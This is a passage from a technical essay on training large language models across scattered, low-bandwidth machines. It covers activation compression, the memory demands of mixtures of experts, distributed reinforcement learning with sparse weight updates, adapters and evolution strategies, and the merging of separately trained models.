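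Pluralis found a way around this by restricting the model so that its activations are easy to compress. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, called the method Protocol Models at first. It relies on the fact that each layer in a modern language model adds its output to a running total, which has 4,096 numbers per token in their main tests. Someone describing points in a room needs three coordinates for each. If all the points lie on one sheet of paper, and the listener knows where the sheet is, two are enough. Ramasinghe and colleagues force everything the layers add to lie on such a "sheet" with 40 dimensions, and give all peers the same matrix U, which describes where it is. The sender computes

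z = (x − f)U

where x is the running total and f is a fixed part that depends only on the token and its position. The receiver can look up f in its own copy of a table, so it recovers the total exactly:

x = zUᵀ + f

Each machine sends only the 40 numbers in z, about a hundredth of the original data. Activation gradients are compressed in the same way. The training program tilts the sheet slightly every 500 steps.

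Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on 64 chips in North America, Europe and Asia, over links as slow as 60 megabits per second. Because they compressed the data sent between chips, the model trained as fast as it did in a single cloud region with links of at least 16 gigabits per second. Without compression, training across the three continents was 13 times slower. A smaller model, with 640 million weights, did slightly better after 12 billion tokens when trained with compression than without it.

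They call the compression lossless, and the receiver does recover every activation exactly. But a model whose layers can write to only 40 of 4,096 dimensions is a more limited model, and later tests suggest that it learns less. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, found a substantial loss of accuracy when both kinds of model trained on the same number of tokens. Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *ResBM*, found that the compressed model's loss was 0.40 to 0.45 nats higher in tests with 2 and 3.5 billion weights, and that the gap was still growing. (A nat is the unit of loss. A loss 0.4 nats higher means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability.)

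Both groups were promoting their own methods, but they reached the same conclusion independently, and Aboudib and colleagues used Pluralis' code. They suggest that the original tests were too short to show the damage. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 640-million-weight model trained on more tokens than the models in most of their comparisons.

ResBM, which Macrocosmos developed, leaves the layers unrestricted and compresses the data only where it passes from one peer to the next. At each boundary, a small encoder network reduces the last layer's output to, say, 40 numbers. The sender adds the first 40 numbers of the running total and transmits the sum, which a decoder on the receiving side expands for the next layer. The 40 transmitted numbers also become the first 40 of the new running total, and the rest are set to zero. This gives 40 of the model's dimensions an unbroken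 path through every boundary and gives gradients a direct way back. Ryabinin and colleagues had already used bottlenecks without this path for mild compression, but when Aboudib and colleagues tried that design at hundredfold compression, with eight stages and a standard training method, the model hardly learned.

With eight or more stages, ResBM's loss was still 0.24 to 0.30 nats above the uncompressed model's, although this gap stayed about the same as training went on. In a more realistic test, with 8 billion weights in seven stages, the gap was 0.15 nats, compared with 0.19 for Pluralis' method. Fewer stages gave a smaller gap, so the model learns less when peers have less memory and it must be split into more stages.

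Closing the gap of 0.15 could take much more computation. If the loss is around 3 nats, the gap is 5 percent. In experiments with DiLoCo by Charles and colleagues, making up for each percent took about 23 percent more computation, which compounds to a factor of 2.8 for 5 percent. This estimate is very rough because the relation comes from different models, and because Aboudib and colleagues compared losses after equal training time, so part of the gap may reflect slower transfers.

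A newer update rule called Muon only slightly narrowed the gap between ResBM and uncompressed models when both used it. A ResBM model with 2 billion weights trained with Muon did catch up with an uncompressed model after 17 billion tokens, but the uncompressed model used an older rule, AdamW, and a company with a data centre can use Muon too.

Milder compression may be a better tradeoff where links are fast enough. Janson and colleagues let each boundary learn its own sheet, and at 16-fold compression their model's loss stayed within about 0.08 nats of that of an uncompressed model with 150 million weights.

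### Orion-100B

The largest model anyone has split in this way over the internet is Macrocosmos' Orion-100B, with 100 billion weights. The network had three replicas, each divided into 16 stages, and each stage ran on one 80-gigabyte A100 chip, for a total of 48 chips. ResBM cut the activations a peer sent at a time from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2, a factor of 64. The three copies of each stage synchronised about every 10 steps, as in DiLoCo. All 16 stages can do this at the same time, each synchronising only its own share of the weights.

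The chips were in five data centres in the United States, where conditions were far better than on home connections. Median speeds were 856 megabits per second for uploads and 1,322 for downloads. Macrocosmos chose this setup for reliability and has yet to open a run of this size to outside participants, so Orion is distributed rather than decentralised training.

Cruz reports that the chips trained at about 65 percent of the speed of similar chips in one place, and at 82 percent during a six-hour stretch in which no peer dropped out. The chips cost as little as $1.25 an hour each. At that price and 65 percent speed, training on them is cheaper only if similar chips in one place cost more than $1.92 an hour each ($1.25 ÷ 0.65).

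This leaves out the pauses for synchronising. Training phases lasted 100.2 minutes on average and the pauses between them 22.2, so the chips were training 82 percent of the time. That lowers η to 0.65 × 0.82 = 0.53 and raises the break-even price to about $2.35. Synchronising every 100 steps, as Cruz proposes, would bring the price back down to $1.97, but ResBM's higher loss raises it again. Orion's penalty is unknown, but if it were the factor of 2.8 estimated above, the break-even price of co-located chips would be more than $6 an hour.

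Orion processed 1.1 billion tokens in about two days before Macrocosmos stopped it to limit the cost. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight, or 2 trillion tokens for a model of this size, so the run covered about a two-thousandth of that. It showed that such a network can maintain its throughput while the loss falls, but it was too short to produce a finished model or show how good one would be.

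At the reported 9,000 tokens per second, 2 trillion tokens would take about seven years on the same network, or eight and a half including the pauses. At the run's actual pace of 1.1 billion tokens in two days, it would take about ten years. Finishing in three months would require about 1,650 chips in about a hundred replicas, and the learning penalty for that many replicas could be severe.

The 48 chips cost $60 an hour in total, or about $4.5 million over eight and a half years. That is slightly more than Marin's run would have cost at the hobbyist's rate, for half as much computation. Newer chips in a data centre therefore seem cheaper per FLOP than scattered old ones, even before counting the higher loss. The comparison changes for people who already own idle chips and pay only for electricity. Cruz also hopes to use interruptible chips, which cloud companies rent out at discounts of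 up to 90 percent.

Pluralis has trained smaller models for much longer. Its *What is Agora?* lists a model with 7.5 billion weights that trained on 36.6 billion tokens in 2025, and Pluralis-8B, which reached 531.8 billion tokens in May 2026. By the usual formula, Pluralis-8B took nearly 40 times as much computation as Orion and about a twentieth as much as Covenant-72B.

Snewin reports that the 2025 run had 303 active participants, many with connections below 100 megabits per second. Machines dropped out so often that some could average their gradients with only a tenth of the other peers in their stage. Pluralis-8B relied much less on outsiders. According to its public dashboard in May 2026, Pluralis supplied 92 percent of the run's computing power with its own machines. The network processed 4.27 tokens per second for each teraFLOP per second of chip capacity, which is 63 percent of the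 6.74 processed by a single server with eight H100 chips and close to Orion's 65 percent.

A network could also mix large and small participants. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined SparseLoCo with compressed pipelines, so that several weak machines can share one replica of the model while stronger peers each hold a whole one. Compressing only some of the replicas gave better results for the amount of data sent than compressing all of them. The largest model tested had a billion weights.

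### Models that need more memory than arithmetic

All these pipelines split dense models, which use every weight on every token. Large open models have mostly moved to mixtures of experts, which need much more memory for the same amount of arithmetic. The first three rows of the table come from *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, a survey by Pan, Li and colleagues (2026).

| Model | Date | Total weights | Active per token | Total ÷ active |
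|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral (8x22B) | April 2024 | 141 billion | 39 billion | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| Marin 535B | November 2026 | 535 billion | 23 billion | 23 |
| EUROPA test model | November 2026 | 952 billion | 33 billion | 29 |

Between Mixtral and Kimi K2, the arithmetic per token fell slightly while the memory needed grew sevenfold. A company with thousands of linked chips has plenty of memory and gets a better model for the same computation. A small participant usually runs out of memory first.

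The last row is a model from EUROPA, a consortium of the company Domyn and two German research institutes. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports that one copy occupied 384 chips of JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany. With DiLoCo or SparseLoCo, each peer would need a machine of that size. The links between JUPITER's servers carry about 25 gigabytes per second for each chip, 2,000 times as much as a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Even so, each chip processed only 90 tokens per second at first. The consortium raised this to about 1,300, partly by removing most of the communication involved in updating the weights. Hundreds of research projects share JUPITER, so a concentrated machine need not belong to an AI company.

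Splitting such a model by layers doesn't make the pieces small enough for home machines. The model has 74 layers, with almost 13 billion weights each. At 16 bytes per weight, each layer needs about 206 gigabytes, slightly more than a B200 GPU holds. Home machines would have to divide the experts inside each layer among themselves and send tokens back and forth.

Placing experts on different peers would multiply the traffic. The model's width is 6,144, so the activations for one token take about 12 kilobytes at two bytes per number. In a 16-stage pipeline, they cross 15 links in the forward pass, for a total of 184 kilobytes. With the experts on different peers, they would travel to 8 experts and back in every layer, for a total of 1,184 crossings and 14.5 megabytes. Sending that much data over a home connection would take more than a second per token, not counting gradients.

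The square-cube law doesn't help here because it favours models that grow by getting wider, and a mixture of experts grows mainly by adding experts. EUROPA's trillion-weight model is only half as wide as GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

A participant with a large server could hold several complete layers with all their experts, and only the small amount of data passed between layers would have to cross the internet. So mixtures of experts may still suit a network of universities or small cloud companies, though they suit gaming cards much less.

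Long texts create a similar difficulty. When a model processes a token, its attention layers compare that token with all the earlier ones, using two sets of activations called keys and values. A text of 100,000 tokens may not fit in one machine's memory, so developers divide it among several, a method called context parallelism. Every machine then has to send its keys and values to all the others, in every layer and at every step. For a model of width 4,096, the keys and values for such a text take up to 1.6 gigabytes per layer, which would take about 44 seconds to send at 300 megabits per second.

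*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, related to Pluralis' compression for pipelines, that cuts this traffic by more than 95 percent. The paper reports that models of about a billion weights trained as fast over 300-megabit links as over 100-gigabit ones, with no loss of quality. Pluralis reported the same about its earlier method, but other groups then measured a gap, so this result needs an outside test too.

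### Running the finished model

Running a model takes much less memory than training it, because running it doesn't require storing gradients or running statistics, and the weights can be rounded heavily. NVIDIA (2026) ran GLM 5.3, an open-weight model with 753 billion weights, on eight of its DGX Spark desktop machines, which have 1 terabyte of memory between them. The rounded model takes about 470 gigabytes. Training the full model would need 12 terabytes at 16 bytes per weight.

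The cluster produced 31 tokens per second for one user, which is comfortable for a conversation. A model with 27 billion weights ran at about 12 tokens per second on a single machine. It was slower than the much larger model on the cluster because it is dense and had one machine instead of eight. A small lab can therefore run some of the largest open models on a desk, even though it could not have trained them.

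A participant with few users will pay more per token than a company with many, however. To generate a token, a chip has to fetch all the active weights from its memory, which usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. If 100 people are using the model at once, the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to all their requests. NVIDIA's desktop cluster generated 67 tokens per second in total for eight simultaneous users, about twice as many as for one.

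They didn't produce eight times as much, probably in part because different requests use different experts. If a model uses 8 of 384 experts per token, a batch of 48 tokens gives each expert one token on average. It takes a batch of 4,800 for each fetch of an expert's weights to serve a hundred tokens on average. The cheapest way to run such a model is therefore to spread the experts over many tightly linked chips and process thousands of requests together. Few organisations besides large AI and cloud companies have enough users for that.

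People whose computers have too little memory for a model can also pool machines over the internet, each running some of the model's layers. BigScience's *Petals*, a volunteer network, runs a model with 70 billion weights at up to 6 tokens per second. The speed is low because each token has to pass through all the machines before work on the next one can begin. If a model is spread over eight machines and each transfer takes 30 milliseconds, one user can't get much more than 4 tokens per second, however fast the chips are.

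Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, ran a 30-billion-weight model on three gaming cards in three US states and found that communication took up 57 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent in a data centre. Their system, BloomBee, puts more layers on each machine to reduce the number of transfers, and starts on the next group of requests while the last one is still in transit. It handled up to 1.76 times as many tokens per second as earlier systems of this kind. They recommend it for jobs that can wait, such as working through a large set of documents, rather than for live conversation. Generating answers for training can also be a job that waits.

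## Reinforcement learning across scattered machines

Reinforcement learning needs much less communication between machines than pretraining does, because most of the computing goes into separate attempts at tasks.

### One round of training

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe the first run of this kind across the world, in which Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights. One round went like this:

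1. The trainer, a cluster under Prime Intellect's control, sent the current weights to the workers, which belonged to volunteers.
2. The workers wrote 16 attempts at each of 256 problems in mathematics and programming, or 4,096 attempts in total.
3. A program scored each attempt, mainly by giving 1 point if the answer was right or the code passed every test, and 0 otherwise.
4. The trainer compared each score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. The trainer made the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely, and the next round began.

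An attempt at a problem depends only on the model's weights, the problem and some random choices. Workers therefore don't need to communicate with each other, and if one drops out, only its unfinished attempts are lost. Each worker sends back text, perhaps 40 kilobytes for 10,000 tokens. A worker also needs far less memory than the trainer because it only runs the model.

In INTELLECT-2 the workers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trainer, or 82 percent of the total. One reason is that the model learns only from attempts that score above or below the average for their problem. When all 16 attempts at a problem got the same score, none of them was useful, and the workers had to generate more to fill the trainer's batch. This happens more often as problems get harder. A model that solves a problem 25 percent of the time will fail all 16 attempts about 1 percent of the time, but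 a model that solves it 1 percent of the time will fail all 16 in 85 percent of cases. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the workers' share to grow for this reason.

### Training on attempts from older weights

In the simplest arrangement, the workers wait while the trainer computes new weights, and the trainer waits while the workers use them. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids this by letting the workers continue with old weights until new ones arrive. *MOLT* (2026), a paper on software for training agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps), reports that asynchronous training was 2.4 times faster than taking turns.

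An attempt from old weights is still useful because a correct solution is correct whichever version of the model wrote it. However, the current model might be more or less likely to write it. The trainer can correct for this by multiplying each token's effect by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the worker wrote it. A token whose probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.25 counts 1.25 times as much. If the ratio is far from 1, the attempt is poor evidence about the current model. In Prime Intellect's next run, which Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe in *INTELLECT-3*, the trainer ignored tokens with ratios below 0.5 or above 5.

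Jaghouar and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion weights learned as well from attempts up to four steps old as from fresh ones. INTELLECT-2 used a delay of two steps, and INTELLECT-3 allowed up to eight. But the delay a model can tolerate depends on the training algorithm. In early trials with a delay of eight steps, Senghaas and colleagues saw the rewards collapse under one popular algorithm, GSPO, and chose another.

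### INTELLECT-2 and its centralised successor

INTELLECT-2's engineering worked well. Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines that contributed attempts. Sending out the weights took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second, while a training step took about 22 minutes. Because the two overlapped, the trainer's chips spent little time idle.

The model improved only slightly. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Training raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 questions and from 64.8 to 64.9 on the 2025 questions. Its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. QwQ had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and Jaghouar and colleagues think that larger gains would need a better starting model or better tasks. The run is therefore good evidence that scattered machines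 can supply a trainer with attempts, but weak evidence about how much a model can improve that way.

Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion weights, in one place. The company used a cluster of 512 H200 chips connected at 400 gigabits per second. In the reinforcement learning stage, 16 of the 60 servers trained the model and 44 generated attempts, so almost three-quarters of the servers did work that machines elsewhere could in principle have done.

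Bandwidth alone doesn't explain why a company with so much experience of scattered training chose a single cluster for its larger model. At INTELLECT-2's speed, a full copy of that model's weights would have taken about 48 minutes to send, and a training step took 25 minutes. Workers could have fetched every second version and still stayed within the limit of eight steps. But a cluster is easier to manage, and Senghaas and colleagues describe a problem that scattered hardware would probably make worse. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model can compute noticeably different probabilities from identical weights, and this can crash a run after several days.

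### Sending only the weights that changed

A model with 32 billion weights takes 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, one copy takes 85 minutes to download. With a training step every 22 minutes, the weights would be almost four versions old before the worker generated its first token. A trillion-weight model would take 44 hours to download.

Most of this data is the same every time. The trainer stores each weight at 32 bits, and almost every weight changes at each step. The workers use a copy rounded to 16 bits, and the rounding removes most of the changes. For example, near 0.02, neighbouring 16-bit values are about 0.00012 apart. At a typical learning rate for this stage, one step moves a weight of that size by about 0.000003, so moving from one value to the next would take about 40 steps in the same direction.

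Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of the rounded weights stay the same from one step to the next in models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Their method, PULSE, sends only the positions and new values of the weights that change. The worker gets exactly the same weights as it would from a full download, so PULSE doesn't impair learning, unlike the compression methods for pretraining. PULSE would work much less well in pretraining, because learning rates there are about a hundred times higher and many more weights would change.

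The pattern also holds for much larger models. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured four models with 8 to 671 billion weights and found that at least 98 percent of the rounded weights stayed the same at each step. After compression, the updates were 60 to 101 times smaller than full copies. The share of weights that change depends on how finely they are rounded. In a test with a 30-billion-weight model, 0.6 percent changed in the usual 16-bit format, 2.4 percent in a finer one, and 0.07 percent at 8 bits.

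Several runs have used sparse updates over long distances. Miahi and Belilovsky tested PULSE on grail, a decentralised network that pays its participants and is described in Templar Research's *grail-v0*. For a model with 7 billion weights, each update was 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full copy. They calculate that a worker on such a model needs a connection of about 0.2 gigabits per second to stay busy 90 percent of the time, compared with 20 gigabits per second if it receives full copies.

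*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on cost. The team trained models of 4 to 14 billion weights on chips in up to four regions of the world and came within 8.91 percent of the speed of a single data centre. The updates were exact and the method allowed a delay of only one step, so η was probably about 0.91. The paper lists 16 H100 chips from two cloud companies at $27 an hour, or $1.69 per chip. Dividing by 0.91 gives $1.85, below the $2.00 to $2.38 per chip it lists for clusters with fast internal links. Ruan and colleagues report a larger advantage, with 1.21 to 1.59 times as many tokens per dollar. Scattered work is therefore already cheaper here at market prices, although the chips were in data centres rather than homes.

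The largest run to use the technique was by Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained a model with 1.04 trillion weights using chips in three regions. The worker machines were in the United States and Europe, had no direct connection to the training cluster, and fetched changes to the weights from ordinary cloud storage. A full copy of the model at 16 bits per weight would be about 2 terabytes, but each update was a few gigabytes. The run was distributed across regions, but it wasn't decentralised, because Cursor controlled all of it.

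*RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a much smaller run by an individual, Miahi. He trained a model with 8.3 billion weights using one B200 chip and 14 Macs, including his own laptop, in four countries. The Macs generated the model's attempts to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers. Its success rate on questions not used in training rose from 29 to 63 percent.

All these runs kept the trainer in one place. Miahi and Belilovsky also tried splitting it among four machines that synchronised as in DiLoCo, and the models learned about as well as with ordinary DiLoCo. For the 7-billion-weight model, each machine sent 1.77 gigabytes per exchange instead of 30.5. But scattering the trainer is still much harder than scattering the workers. The machines could take at most eight steps between exchanges, far fewer than in pretraining, because the workers' attempts would otherwise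 have been too out of date.

### Training a small adapter

Another way to save data is to leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces each matrix of weights W with

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant, and B and A are two thin matrices that the trainer adjusts. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, the lowest setting, B is a single column and A a single row, so together they have only 8,192. Workers download W once and after that need only the new B and A. An adapter of 500 megabytes takes 40 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second.

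In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reported that even rank-1 adapters, despite their small size, did as well as training all the weights in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The models had about 8 billion weights.

A small adapter can be enough for reinforcement learning because the training gives a model very little information. If the score is simply right or wrong, each attempt provides at most one bit, however long it is. One of the experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or at most 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter for the model had 3 million weights, more than enough to store that information. This stage also needs so much generation because a worker may have to write thousands of tokens for each bit.

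A more extreme version, TinyLoRA, reached 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training just 13 numbers (26 bytes), according to the abstract of *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reproduced on Lukas' Notes. The score probably reflects the starting model as much as the method. That model came from the Qwen2.5 series, which Thinking Machines Lab avoided in some tests because the models' pretraining data had already improved their mathematics.

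Adapters also reduce the memory and computation the trainer needs. At 16 bytes per weight, training every weight of a 32-billion-weight model takes 512 gigabytes of memory. With an adapter, the trainer needs little more than the 64 gigabytes for running the model, plus room for activations. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results, estimates that training an adapter takes about two-thirds as much computation as full training.

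Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters fall behind when the training data contains more information than they can hold, as in pretraining, and that they sometimes perform poorly with large batches. Its reinforcement learning tests covered only mathematics, so it is less clear that a tiny adapter would be enough for a model learning many skills at once.

### Returning only a seed and a score

Evolution strategies do away with gradients entirely. Each worker makes a small random change to the weights, tries the changed model on some tasks and reports its score. The update is

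θ ← θ + α × (average of Fᵢεᵢ)

where εᵢ is worker i's random change and Fᵢ is how far its score was above or below average. Suppose a weight is 0.50. One worker tries 0.51 and solves 60 percent of the tasks, and another tries 0.49 and solves 50 percent. The update moves the weight up. In reality, every worker changes all the weights at once, so one result reveals very little about any single weight, and the method has to average over many workers.

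The random changes are as large as the model, but the machines don't have to send them. A computer produces random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A worker can therefore send just its seed and its score, perhaps 12 bytes, and every other machine can reconstruct the change. With a thousand workers, each machine would download about 12 kilobytes per update. No machine has to compute gradients, so the system doesn't need a trainer with a large memory.

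Researchers long assumed that this approach couldn't handle large models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to use it to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation it needs with a method called EGGROLL, which builds each random change from two thin matrices, as in LoRA. The changes from different workers add up, so the combined update can still alter a weight matrix in every direction.

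Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that for a model of width 4,096, using the thinnest possible matrices adds only about 0.1 percent to the random error. They also developed a version that needs one trial per random change instead of two. Given the same computing time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion weights, and significantly worse in none. These tests compare two forms of evolution strategies, so they don't show whether either needs less computation than ordinary reinforcement learning.

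The table compares the methods for a model with 32 billion weights. The sparse update assumes a hundredfold saving.

| Method | Sent to each worker per update | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 64 GB | 85 minutes | 32 billion weights (INTELLECT-2) |
| Sparse update | 640 MB | 51 seconds | 1.04 trillion (Composer 2) |
| Adapter | 500 MB | 40 seconds | about 8 billion |
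| Evolution strategies, 1,000 workers | 12 KB | under a second | 14 billion |

Sparse updates are the safest choice because they don't change the training and already work at the largest scale. Evolution strategies would suit home computers best, but they have the least supporting evidence.

SAPO, a method from the company Gensyn, avoids sending weights at all. Each participant trains a separate model and shares only the model's attempts with the others. *SAPO, Efficient LM Post-Training with Collective RL* describes a controlled test with eight models of 0.5 billion weights each. A group that uses SAPO ends up with many small models rather than one large one.

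### Long tasks

Bandwidth, then, is no longer much of an obstacle, but other changes in reinforcement learning make it harder for scattered groups to keep up. One is that tasks are getting longer. INTELLECT-3 learned to fix software bugs in attempts of up to 200 turns and 65,536 tokens. A desktop machine that generates 12 tokens per second, the speed NVIDIA measured for a 27-billion-parameter model, would need an hour and a half for an attempt of that many tokens, not counting time spent waiting for tools.

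With a training step every 25 minutes, such an attempt would be almost four versions old when it arrived, which is acceptable under a limit of eight. In a bigger project that took a step every five minutes, the same attempt would be 18 versions old and useless. Slow machines are therefore most useful to projects with more time between training steps. Long tasks do help scattered groups in one way, because a minute spent downloading weights hardly matters if the attempt takes an hour.

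In a mixture-of-experts model, small numerical differences can lead a worker and the trainer to choose different experts for the same token. To prevent this in Composer 2, the workers recorded which experts they had used in every layer, and the trainer largely reused those choices. For a model with 74 layers and 8 experts per token, like EUROPA's, that is 592 choices per token. At two bytes each, they would add about 78 megabytes to what a worker sends back for a 65,536-token attempt. A home connection can handle this, but it is much more data than the text alone.

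### Practice environments

Reinforcement learning also needs an environment for the model to practise in, made up of a set of tasks, the tools the model may use and a program that scores the result. For a mathematics problem, the environment can be a short script that checks the answer. A programming agent needs a whole computer with a project installed, where it can run commands and tests.

These computers are a large expense in themselves. INTELLECT-3 used more than 4,000 isolated environments at once for programming problems, and its developers prepared over 20,000 software projects for the model to work on. Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in each of several clusters, and each machine can run a web browser and a full set of programming tools. Such machines mostly need ordinary processors rather than GPUs and don't have to be near the trainer, so a scattered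 group could spread them out too, though someone would still have to pay for them.

Private environments are harder to match. Cursor trains its model using a copy of its product's internal systems, so the model learns with nearly the same tools that customers will use. An outside group can build something similar but can't copy the original.

Open groups have a growing supply of their own environments. By late 2025, contributors had released more than 500 on Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, and INTELLECT-3 used only a small part of them. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that many people with different expertise can build environments separately, which suits open projects. But the quality of the environments matters most, and Feuer found very little good public data for this stage, which suggests that 500 environments are not yet enough.

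### Budgets and starting models

More spending on reinforcement learning still seems to produce better models. INTELLECT-3's scores were rising when training stopped, with no sign of levelling off. Its cluster ran for two months, or about 750,000 chip-hours, including trial runs and an earlier stage of fine-tuning. That would cost roughly $2 million at the hobbyist's price of $2.90 per chip-hour. A company that could afford ten times as much would probably have kept training and got a better model.

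A group also needs a good model to start with. INTELLECT-2 began with QwQ-32B, INTELLECT-3 with a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot, another Chinese company. In each case, someone else had already paid for the pretraining and released the weights. If such companies stopped releasing weights, scattered groups would have to fall back on models like Covenant-72B, or on open projects like Marin.

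A smaller developer can do very well if it starts with a good model. INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model on all six tests that Senghaas and colleagues report, including AIME 2025 (88.0 against 82.0) and a programming test (69.3 against 61.5). DeepSeek contributed to this result, because the earlier fine-tuning relied heavily on solutions written by its R1 model. Composer 2, which is built on Kimi K2.5, scored 61.3 on Cursor's own programming test, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5, though some of that gain came from additional pretraining.

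### Who has gained so far

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than any form of pretraining. About four-fifths of the computation can go to workers that never communicate with each other. AuroraRL's η is about 0.91, while Covenant-72B's is perhaps 0.63, even on a favourable reading of that run. Small groups benefit when they want a model for a particular purpose. Fourteen Macs and one rented chip were enough to double a small model's success rate at searching research papers.

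At larger scales, techniques that reduce communication between machines have so far done more to help individual companies spread out their training than to help independent owners train a leading model together. In December 2025, Epoch AI considered INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralised run of this kind, and the later runs on grail and the Macs used models about a quarter of its size. Over the same period, Cursor applied sparse updates to a model more than thirty times larger. Cursor had the money, the environments and the customers, and needed the technique only to use chips in more places.

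This could change if open groups find a way to combine their specialised work. One group could train a copy of an open model on chemistry and another could train a copy on law, each with its own environments and a few chips. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest merging such models afterwards, but consider it an open question whether merging works for reasoning.

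## Combining separately trained parts

Contributors to open-source software work at different times, mostly without talking to each other. Each one copies the program, changes a few files and sends the changes back for the maintainers to merge. Building a model this way would avoid most of the trouble with slow links, because each group could train for weeks and upload its work once. But a model's weights all work together and aren't divided by function like a program's files, so nobody can identify which ones hold its knowledge of chemistry.

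### When averaging works

The simplest way to combine two models is to average them, weight by weight. Take a toy model that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. A model with weights of 1 and 6 multiplies by 6, and so does one with weights of 6 and 1. Averaging the two gives a model with weights of 3.5 and 3.5, which multiplies by 12.25. Suppose instead that two models start from the same weights, 2 and 3, and training moves one to 2.1 and 3.0 and the other to 2.0 and 3.1. They multiply by 6.3 and 6.2, and their average multiplies by about 6.25.

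A large network can do the same job with its internal units in a different order, so two models trained from scratch usually end up with incompatible arrangements. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) describes a conjecture that averaging two such models would work after reordering their units to match. Models branched from one trained parent mostly don't need this reordering. Researchers picture them as lying in the same valley of a loss landscape. *Flat oceans* (2026) reports that loss stays low along the straight line between most networks branched from one parent, while independently trained networks have much larger loss barriers between them.

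In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an image model 72 times with different settings. The best copy classified 80.4 percent of test images correctly, and averaging the weights of only the copies that improved accuracy raised this to 81.0 percent. On unusual images, the average of all 72 copies scored 51.5 percent, compared with 47.8 percent for the best copy. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single copy.

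Those copies all learned the same task, but contributors to an open project would want to add different skills. Models with different skills often merge badly even when they started as copies of the same model. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, averaged the weights of a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist, both descended from Qwen2.5-7B. On school mathematics problems, the specialists scored 84.4 and 81.8, while the merged model scored 22.0.

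Lee and colleagues can often predict such a collapse from the weights alone. They measure how much the specialists' changes to each weight in the base model differ. If one specialist raises a weight by 0.03 and the other lowers it by 0.01, the average change is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0004. A score based on this variance flagged five of seven harmful merges and none of fifteen harmless ones. The team then predicted the results of fourteen more merges before testing them and got twelve right. The calculation takes minutes on an ordinary processor, so a project could check contributions before merging them.

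Repairing a bad merge is harder. Lee and colleagues' method removes averaged changes that are small compared with the differences between the contributors' changes, and brings the school mathematics score back up to 81.4. But on MATH-500, a more difficult test, the repaired model scored 30.2, against 53.6 for the mathematics specialist. The repaired model stays close to the base model and loses much of what the contributors taught it.

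Longer training makes plain averaging riskier. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained small adapters for five skills on models of up to 4 billion weights. When they trained each adapter for five times as long as was best for it alone, the adapters' plain average lost 14 to 23 points. Merging methods that first drop small or conflicting changes still worked well, and often worked best with overtrained adapters.

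It is still unclear why some merges fail. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that some text classifiers trained on the same task from the same starting point still ended up in separate valleys. One group behaved as if it looked only at which words were present, while another relied on sentence structure. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) finds that collapse correlates with incompatible internal representations but hardly at all with conflicts between weights. This finding fits poorly with the success of Lee and colleagues' score, which uses only the weights.

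DiLoCo's frequent averaging keeps its replicas from drifting far apart. A contributor who works alone for a month has no such correction.

### Branch-Train-Merge

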